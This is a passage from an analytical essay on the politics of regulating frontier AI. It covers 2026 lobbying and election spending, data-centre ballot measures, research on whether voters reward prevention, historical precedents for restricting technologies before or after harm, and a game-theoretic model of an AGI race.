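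Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), bringing their nine-month totals to about $5.6 million and $3.8 million. These are still modest sums for the technology industry. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

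Far more money went into the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-linked groups by late September.

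Most of this money went to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) cites Federal Election Commission records showing that it raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its associated nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

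Estimates of what the networks spent vary, probably because some count only money spent directly on particular races. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own count, more than $63 million for Public First. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

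The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI. Sledge calculates from the commission's records that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him in June's Democratic primary. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

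Voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future supported and 10 of the 17 whom Public First supported. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates were in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

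This is some evidence against the idea that concentrated interests can simply buy the policies they want, but win rates are a poor measure of influence because they leave out the bills that politicians were deterred from proposing, which nobody can count. Other politicians saw an industry network spend $8 million against a legislator because of a law he had written, and some may have decided to avoid the subject.

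The split between the networks also resembles the divided industry that Callander hoped for, though regulators had no part in creating it. In Olson's terms, Anthropic and a few wealthy donors are paying for a cause whose beneficiaries would never have organised themselves. But the cause then depends on donors whose interests may change.

### Two readings of the calls for regulation

By the autumn of 2026, many leaders of AI companies said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI, and some wanted development to slow down. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it was unclear how much oversight they would accept. The accord that several of them signed with President Trump in September is voluntary.

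These leaders may believe what they say. They have seen what their models can do in tests, and some have warned of a catastrophe for years. An executive who was afraid would also want a law that bound competitors, so that the company would not lose customers by slowing down.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave a less flattering account, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because legal shops had to close. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists and the large developers to the bootleggers. Rules that weigh more heavily on small firms can protect large ones from competition. The leading developers face plenty of competition, since leadership has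 alternated between five or six companies and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

The institute accepts that a company may sincerely share the campaigners' concerns, but argues that the resulting rules damage competition just as much either way. If the institute is right, knowing a company's motives would do little to help legislators decide whether to adopt the rule the company wants.

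The fight over California's SB 1047 is a rough test of whether AI companies call for regulation to hurt competitors or because they are sincerely worried. The bill covered only the most expensive models, so it would have burdened the leading developers and spared most of their smaller rivals. A company with the first motive should have opposed it, and one with the second had a reason to support at least its general aim. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and that OpenAI opposed the bill the following year. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. The companies' conduct is a good reason to distrust general statements in favour of regulation, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a company can want regulation and still think a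 particular bill is badly written.

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits the sincere reading better. It delayed training its next models and funded a campaign for stricter rules, both expensive. But a company that already spends heavily on safety would lose less than its competitors if a law required everyone to do so. A slowdown for all developers would also help the leading company stay ahead.

The companies' lobbying can be read in the same two ways. Anthropic lobbied on technology export controls, which could keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments and would also hold back Chinese competitors. OpenAI sought protection from antitrust law for companies that share information. Companies may need that protection to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but they could also use it to agree to limit competition.

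Legislators can examine who would bear the costs of a rule, even though outsiders can't determine what executives really believe. Legislators also need to watch for standards that only one technical approach can meet. Callander warns that early companies may lobby for such standards and that later ones may copy the established approach to avoid a political fight, leaving better methods unexplored.

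The R Street Institute would rely instead on private arrangements, such as insurance and voluntary standards, because suppliers of poor safety guarantees would lose customers. This could work for harms to the customers themselves, but it would do much less about an engineered pandemic, since most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

### Data centres

AI data centres have produced very different politics. Their costs are local and visible. In Ohio, voters complained about rising electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The gains are partly concentrated too, so in Wilson's table the conflict is closer to interest-group politics.

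On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the other 40, which are grouped here by effect.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 |
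| Banned large ones only, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Introduced zoning rules | 2 |
| Required voter approval for certain projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 |
| Expressed opposition in a non-binding vote | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Refused to rezone land or approve plans for particular sites | 6 |

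Many of the bans applied only above a threshold, most often 25 megawatts of electricity demand, so they blocked the very large facilities that AI companies want. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on facilities using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it.

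Residents did most of the organising. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, reports that 31 of the 38 measures on a September list had qualified through citizens' petitions. An opposition group quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a stake in the issue, but even a much smaller gap would be striking.

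Olson's argument helps explain this. In a small town, a few hundred neighbours each have a lot to lose, know each other, and can collect enough signatures themselves. Campaigners also tried to add a ban on facilities above 25 megawatts to Ohio's constitution, but at that larger scale they failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by the July deadline.

The votes will probably have little effect on latent risks. WVXU reports that Ohio projects with permits are likely to go ahead, and a company that can't build in one town can look for another. None of the measures limits what a model may do. They may even help some of the industry. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* points out that owners of existing data centres will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. These owners resemble Yandle's bootleggers, although the campaigners never intended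 to help them.

Some politicians are trying to join the two causes. William Lawrence, who won a Michigan seat in Congress in November, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This could give people worried about latent risks the organised allies they lack, much as opponents of leaded petrol gained an ally in the car industry because of smog. But many of the new allies mainly want lower electricity bills and quieter neighbourhoods, and they may lose interest if developers pay for their own power and build somewhere else.

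## Whether voters reward prevention

People who would each gain a little from a safety rule rarely organise to demand it, but they can still vote for politicians who adopt one. If enough of them did, politicians would have a good reason to act before harm was visible, even when an industry lobbied against it. Most research on this concerns natural disasters, because floods and storms happen often enough for political scientists to compare government spending on preparation with how people later voted.

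### Votes after disaster spending

In the best-known study, published in 2009, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared presidential election results in US counties with federal spending there on disaster preparedness and relief. Malhotra reports on Good Authority, a political science website, that if relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points at the next presidential election, but higher spending on preparedness brought no gain.

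Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage, while relief, usually cheques for victims, did nothing to reduce future damage.

In a county of 200,000 people, half of whom vote, an extra $9 of relief per person would cost $1.8 million and win the president's party about 770 votes. The same money spent on preparedness would prevent about $27 million of damage but win no votes, so a president who cared only about the next election would choose relief.

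Healy and Malhotra had voting records but no data on opinions, so they could only suggest reasons for their results. Voters may not know about preparedness spending, may care too little about the future, or may prefer a cheque to a flood wall that everyone shares. Politicians may also expect a successor to get the credit. Public attention also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and flood walls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. In 2008 only 2 percent named flood protection as a top concern, though repairs in between may explain part of the drop.

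### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Voters can fail to reward prevention even when they are neither ignorant nor short-sighted. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model an election in which fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters. These voters still re-elect incumbents at very high rates, and they would punish any who spent more.

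Prevention is hard for voters to judge because only politicians know their own motives. A governor who orders a flood wall may want to protect the town or give a friend the contract, and the election usually comes before any flood shows whether the wall was worth building.

An invented example shows how this can lead to too little prevention. Suppose 80 percent of governors are public-spirited and 20 percent are self-serving. Voters can see how much a governor spends on flood walls, but not whether the walls are needed. Only 5 percent of the public-spirited governors spend heavily, because the rest expect voters to be suspicious of heavy spending. Half of the self-serving governors spend heavily, because they profit from the contracts. Heavy spenders then make up 14 percent of all governors, and about 71 percent of them are self-serving, compared with about 12 percent of governors who spend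 little.

An untried challenger has a 20 percent chance of being self-serving. Sensible voters therefore replace the heavy spenders and re-elect the other 86 percent of governors, even though they know most of them are neglecting the flood walls. If all the public-spirited governors spent heavily, voters would no longer find heavy spending suspicious, but no governor can bring that about alone.

The model shows that low spending on prevention doesn't prove voters are foolish, but not that this suspicion drives real elections. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness spending had no effect on votes, which fits voter ignorance somewhat better than voter punishment. However, if politicians expect voters to punish this spending, few will spend enough for researchers to observe the punishment.

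### What people say they want

For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed American adults about disaster spending, 2,932 of them in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after the Covid pandemic had faded from the news. They defined prevention as spending in advance to prevent a disaster and relief as spending later to respond to one, and warned respondents that more spending might require higher taxes. When respondents had to choose a priority in 2021, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

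People sometimes invent an opinion because a survey asks for one, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that these views already existed. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked respondents to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30 percent brought up prevention and 33 percent brought up relief. The researchers later gave respondents nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief. Arguments for either kind of spending reduced support for the other by a similar, modest amount, and prevention stayed well ahead.

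They also asked how likely respondents were to re-elect a hypothetical governor. Some governors had spent more on prevention or relief and had "increased taxes and cut other government programs to pay for it". Others had refused to spend more, to avoid those costs. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

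In an earlier survey, which Gilens and colleagues cite, Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. The federal government spends between two and fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention, so the median respondent wanted a large shift toward prevention.

This is strong evidence about what people want, but much weaker evidence about how they vote. Gilens and colleagues weighted their sample to resemble the country but did not draw it at random. The taxes were hypothetical, with no amount specified. Most importantly, respondents learned exactly what each governor had done and had little else to judge by. A real voter may never hear about a flood wall, and also has to consider the governor's party, the schools and the price of petrol.

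Gilens and colleagues also looked for real votes, and found twelve state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were referendums that legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82 percent of these, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period. With only eleven cases, that difference is less than one measure. The votes do show that people will pay for prevention when it is described on the ballot, since Texas voters approved $800 million for flood mitigation and New Jersey voters approved $400 million for dams and flood control. But in a referendum people vote on the spending separately from any politician, so these results can't show whether anyone would be re-elected for it.

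### How the findings fit together

Voters can want prevention and still fail to reward it if they don't know who provided it. The people in the survey knew what each governor had spent, while most voters in the counties Healy and Malhotra studied probably had no idea what the federal government had spent on preparedness there. Relief is more visible because it comes just after a disaster, when reporters are present and victims know who sent the cheque.

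Politicians may make this worse by misjudging voters. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise a flood wall, so voters don't hear about it or reward it, and the legislators see no reason to change their minds.

Distrust could also matter, although the survey offers some evidence against it. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. But they were judging prevention in general, and might have been more suspicious of a particular governor and contractor. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short, a co-author of the survey, says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and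 officials explain why it is needed. Voters in Gailmard and Patty's model can't check whether the spending is wasteful.

The right remedy depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If voters don't know about prevention, politicians should advertise it. If voters know about it but suspect politicians' motives, advertising a large budget could backfire, and an independent auditor who confirmed that the work was needed would help more.

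### What the polls on AI asked

Most Americans also favour caution on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Wiblin, who wants Congress to slow the race between AI companies, cites similar figures, with 67 percent thinking AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development.

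The question about safety rules is more informative than the one about pace because it mentions a downside, slower development. But that loss is abstract for most people, and they might answer differently if the downside were a delayed cancer drug or a lost job in their town. A December 2025 poll gave respondents a stronger reason to prefer speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

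Respondents to the same poll agreed on caution but were divided over who should enforce it. Twenty-eight percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. A politician who proposes a federal regulator therefore can't assume that every voter who wants caution will support it.

These questions also combine very different worries. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because it could help build a biological weapon, or because it could take their job as a translator. Worry about jobs is common. In November 2025, 58 percent of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years, and only 10 percent expected the reverse, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*. Safety rules could also mean anything from protecting children who use chatbots to preventing a loss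 of human control.

The poll that came closest to asking about catastrophic risk was about superintelligent AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters opposed companies building it. Electricity bills probably don't explain that opposition, but fear for jobs or dislike of large technology companies might explain some of it. The result suggests that many Americans are uneasy about the most advanced systems, but it doesn't show that most expect a catastrophe.

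### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, 23 percent of voters said "AI and data centers" were crucial to their vote for the House, and another 33 percent called the issue a major factor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, but that it is unclear what Congress will do with it.

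The mandate is weaker than 56 percent suggests, because voters could call several issues important, and AI and data centres came last of the five listed. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that 90 percent called government corruption important and 89 percent the cost of living. When voters in another exit poll had to choose a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing against Republicans, which seems about as high as this evidence allows.

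NBC's question also treated AI and data centres as one issue, so a voter worried about engineered pandemics and a voter worried about a noisy data centre next door would have given the same answer. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 76 percent of respondents in the same poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. Voters also opposed data centres in the local ballot measures. Neither result shows how many voters were thinking about catastrophic risk.

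A survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026 comes closer to separating these concerns, because it asked people to explain their views of data centres in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65 percent opposed having a data centre in their community. Damage to the environment was the most common concern, at 28 percent. Another 15 percent mentioned quality of life and 10 percent the cost of water and electricity. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry, and that group would include people worried about privacy or corporate power as well as disaster.

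CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good, and that those voters tended to oppose local data centres. But people who dislike a data centre may come to distrust AI as a result, so the finding doesn't show which view came first.

The election result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI safety. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on which party voters trusted more to handle AI. Democrats then won large majorities in both houses of Congress. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. This is some evidence that data centres affected votes, but opponents may also have differed from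 other voters in ways the survey did not measure.

A state primary in Utah suggests that voters will sometimes punish a politician for a harm that hasn't happened yet. Stuart Adams, the president of Utah's Senate, had promoted Stratos, a proposed AI campus near the Great Salt Lake that could draw up to 9 gigawatts of power. He also chaired the state body that approved its early plans. Residents feared it would use scarce water and strain the electricity grid. In June 2026 Adams lost his Republican primary by 43 percent to 34, Broadband Breakfast reports, and two county commissioners who had backed the project also lost.

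The project was still a plan, so these voters were acting on a forecast. But they already knew what a water shortage was like and which officials had supported the plan. By contrast, voters may not learn that a dangerous AI model exists until after its release, and they would struggle to say which politician could have stopped it.

A politician who votes for AI safety rules therefore probably has little to fear from voters, but the polls give no good reason to expect a reward. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with hypothetical governors. Respondents would choose between a governor who delayed a popular AI product for six months of safety tests and one who let it go on sale, then explain their choice. The explanations would matter as much as the totals, because voters may suspect that a safety rule exists to protect large AI companies from competitors, much as they might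 suspect that a flood wall was built to enrich the governor's friends. Publishing the results of independent tests would help reduce that suspicion. If a test found a serious danger and the developer fixed it before release, voters could also credit a politician with something specific.

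## Whether a visible event has to come first

Governments have restricted a few technologies before anyone was hurt, and many accidents have changed very little. Still, many people who work on AI policy think governments won't seriously restrict frontier AI until something has gone visibly wrong, because politicians can expect more blame after a disaster than credit for preventing one. Some even hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from.

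### How an event opens a window

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the usual theory in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as explaining how governments make policy when there is more than one way to think about a problem. Kingdon pictured three streams that flow mostly separately: problems that people want officials to fix, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a short period in which somebody can attach a proposal to a problem while politicians are willing to act. Attention soon moves elsewhere, so anyone who wants to use the window usually needs to have a proposal already written.

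A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda, and it can open a window for policy change. It doesn't have to injure anyone. The 1985 report of measurements showing the ozone hole and the 2022 launch of ChatGPT were both focusing events.

A law passed after a visible event may have little to do with that event. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, mainly about high prices, and by 1962 his bill was at risk of failing. That July, newspapers reported that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, and that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market. Congress passed a drug law within three months. Its best-known provision made companies prove that a new medicine works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. Other provisions, such as tighter rules for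 testing drugs on people, were more relevant to what had happened. After an AI accident, legislators might pass whichever bill was ready, even if it would not have prevented the accident.

Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. Interest groups often respond by trying to widen the issue or contain it. His book *After Disaster* compares the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and public outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock. Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

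An AI incident whose only visible trace is computer logs may be closer to Three Mile Island. If "focusing event" simply means an event that changed the agenda, the theory of focusing events can't be wrong. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* avoids this problem by defining focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, and cautions that they work differently at different times and in different fields.

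### Restrictions that came before the harm

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and he postponed the experiment. By 1974 other laboratories could easily join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July that year Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments.

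About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Riskier experiments, for example, would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines. The moratorium had been voluntary, but researchers now had to follow the guidelines to keep their federal funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies. The agency began relaxing them in 1978, as evidence grew that the experiments were much safer than scientists had feared.

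Blinding lasers were closer to use. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and accidents had shown that a beam could destroy the retina. Sweden and Switzerland called for limits on lasers as anti-personnel weapons at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together experts to study the injuries. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. There is no confirmed case of an army using such a weapon in battle. The protocol does not cover lasers that blind people incidentally while serving another purpose, so armies kept the uses they valued most.

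In the third case, the harm is still only a forecast. Many of the molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that "mirror bacteria", built entirely from the opposite forms, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators. Nobody has made such a bacterium, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. The group, some of whom had been working towards mirror-image cells, asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful in medicines.

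Scientists and officials discussed the warning further at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. In 2026 restraint still seemed to depend mainly on researchers and funders, with no binding rule written specifically for mirror bacteria. The case is good evidence that scientists will sometimes warn against their own work, but it does not yet show that governments will act on such a warning.

### Restrictions that came after it

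A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers examined, and the first rules on dust in asbestos factories followed in 1931. Those rules did little for the builders and shipyard workers who handled the finished material. Researchers established the link with lung cancer in 1955 and with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. In 1999 Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in use.

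Doctors could see much of this harm for most of the century, but there was never a sudden event. Workers fell ill one at a time. Far more died than in many famous accidents, but the deaths were spread over many decades.

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and its manufacturer promoted it as exceptionally safe. By 1960 doctors had begun to report nerve damage in patients. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company he suspected the drug was causing babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew it within two weeks. By then women in dozens of countries had taken it during pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects.

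Doctors identified the cause partly because such limb defects are normally so rare that a few dozen cases in one region stood out. If thalidomide had instead slightly raised the rate of a common condition, it might have stayed on sale for many more years.

### What the five cases have in common

| | Visible harm when the restriction came | Substitute | Who bore the cost | Time from first credible warning |
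|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | None | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Researchers, mainly through delay | 5 years, to the 1976 guidelines |
| **Blinding lasers** | Accidental eye injuries, but no confirmed battlefield victims of weapons designed to blind | Other weapons, and lasers for aiming | A few armies and manufacturers | 9 years, to the 1995 protocol |
| **Mirror bacteria** | None | Ordinary bacteria and single mirror-image molecules, for most purposes | A small number of researchers | Voluntary restraint at once, but no specific binding rule known by 2026 |
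| **Asbestos (Britain)** | Lung disease, and later cancer | Partial at first, better after about 1950 | Asbestos companies and the many industries that used it | 33 years to the first rules, 101 to a full ban |
| **Thalidomide (West Germany)** | Thousands of injured children | Other sedatives | One manufacturer and its licensees | Under 2 weeks from the warning about birth defects to withdrawal by the company |

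Governments can impose restrictions before harm is visible, as they did with the recombinant DNA guidelines, the laser protocol and the American ban on most CFC aerosols. Visible harm doesn't always lead to restrictions, either. Asbestos stayed on sale for decades after doctors had described the disease it causes, and the deaths of workers making leaded petrol in 1924 didn't keep it off the market.

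Acting early is also different from acting quickly. The withdrawal of thalidomide was the fastest response in the table, but it came too late for the children already injured. Diplomats took nine years over blinding lasers and were still in time, because no army had put the weapons into general use. Governments that want to act before harm therefore need either a long warning or a fast procedure, and with frontier AI the warning may be short.

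The early restrictions were narrow and affected few people, who could usually get most of what they wanted in another way. Scientists whose own work was at stake raised two of the three alarms. A general restriction on frontier AI would have few of these advantages, though a ban on one especially dangerous use might have more.

Five cases are too few to support a firm rule. Four yes-or-no features, such as whether there was a substitute, can combine in sixteen ways, so these cases can't show which feature made the difference. They were also included because their outcomes are well known, while most warnings that led to neither a rule nor a disaster have been forgotten. A fairer test would draw a random sample of credible warnings, as Hammitt and colleagues did with risks, and record what governments did about each.

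### When a warning leads to an agreement

Nuclear accidents show how much the international response to a disaster can vary. After Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators improved operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but signed no treaty. About five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping countries respond. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but led only to a non-binding action plan.

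Comparing these accidents with the ozone treaty and recent epidemics suggests five conditions that help turn a warning event into an international agreement:

- An institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together already exists.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests are reasonably well aligned.
- A workable solution is ready.

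Chernobyl met all five conditions. Scientists could trace the fallout over Europe to a single Soviet reactor, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the engineers and lawyers to draft a treaty. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad. Covid spread worldwide, and a global health agency already existed, but governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. They reached a pandemic agreement in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation, but the United States did not join, and the agreement includes no direct power of enforcement.

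Chatham House, a London think tank, drew a similar list of conditions from Covid, the 2008 financial crisis and WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack. It expects lasting rules to follow most often when a problem is undeniable, harms all the major powers about equally, and falls in a field with trusted experts and an existing body to coordinate them. In 2008 banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries were already there to respond. Under one of the resulting reforms, regulators score the world's largest banks, and any bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Some people want this kind of trigger for AI, but regulators adopted it for banks only after a crisis.

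The WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but the attack led to very few international rules. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

These lists are useful for planning, but they aren't tested predictions. They come from cases whose outcomes were already known, and the conditions are loose enough that one can usually find an unmet one when no treaty followed. Fukushima fits neither list well, because the cause was clear and the same nuclear agency was available as after Chernobyl, yet no new treaty followed, possibly because the conventions signed after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gaps. The evidence more firmly suggests that the scale of the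 harm is a poor guide to the response. Covid killed at least seven million people and led to a slower and weaker agreement than Chernobyl did.

Judging by these conditions, an AI disaster might well fail to produce a treaty. No international body for AI has the nuclear agency's combination of expertise and standing. Developers traced the intrusions of 2026 to their own models, but an attack by someone running a copy of a published model would be much harder to trace. Governments could improve some of these conditions in advance, for example by agreeing on how to jointly investigate a serious incident. Small events can also help. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators formed a worldwide association modeled on the American institute founded after Three Mile Island.

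### A race in which a warning changes nothing

A more pessimistic argument holds that even a clearly understood disaster would not slow countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking at most or all tasks. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that must each decide whether to deploy such a system first. The leader pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. The probability that it is safe is π. If it isn't, both countries suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

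- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 2, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each country 100. The leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the system, but each would rather lead than follow. If an accident then convinces both countries that a disaster would cost 200, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 40, so leading is still better by 14.

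Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes over which countries deploy despite an expected loss. In the example, this range runs from 2.5 to 27.5 when a disaster causes a loss of 100, and from 2.5 to 52.5 when it causes a loss of 200. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which countries race against their own interests.

A warning can even speed up the race if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. Its advantage from leading then rises from 24 to 34 when the harm from a disaster doubles from 100 to 200.

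The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. In the model, if one country holds back, the other still deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan defends this assumption by treating the race as already under way, with the rival's acceleration as the default. He also contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

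To test the assumption, suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that the rival will deploy if the first country waits. If neither deploys, both get zero. The other numbers stay the same.

| If the first country waits, the rival | Cost of disaster | Payoff from leading | Payoff from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly deploys | 100 | −6 | −20 | Lead |
| Certainly deploys | 200 | −26 | −40 | Lead |
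| Has a 50 percent chance of deploying | 100 | −6 | −10 | Lead |
| Has a 50 percent chance of deploying | 200 | −26 | −20 | Wait |

The warning now changes the decision. A country that waits has some chance of avoiding disaster, so the loss from a disaster no longer cancels out. If that loss is 200, waiting is better when the chance that the rival deploys is below 65 percent.

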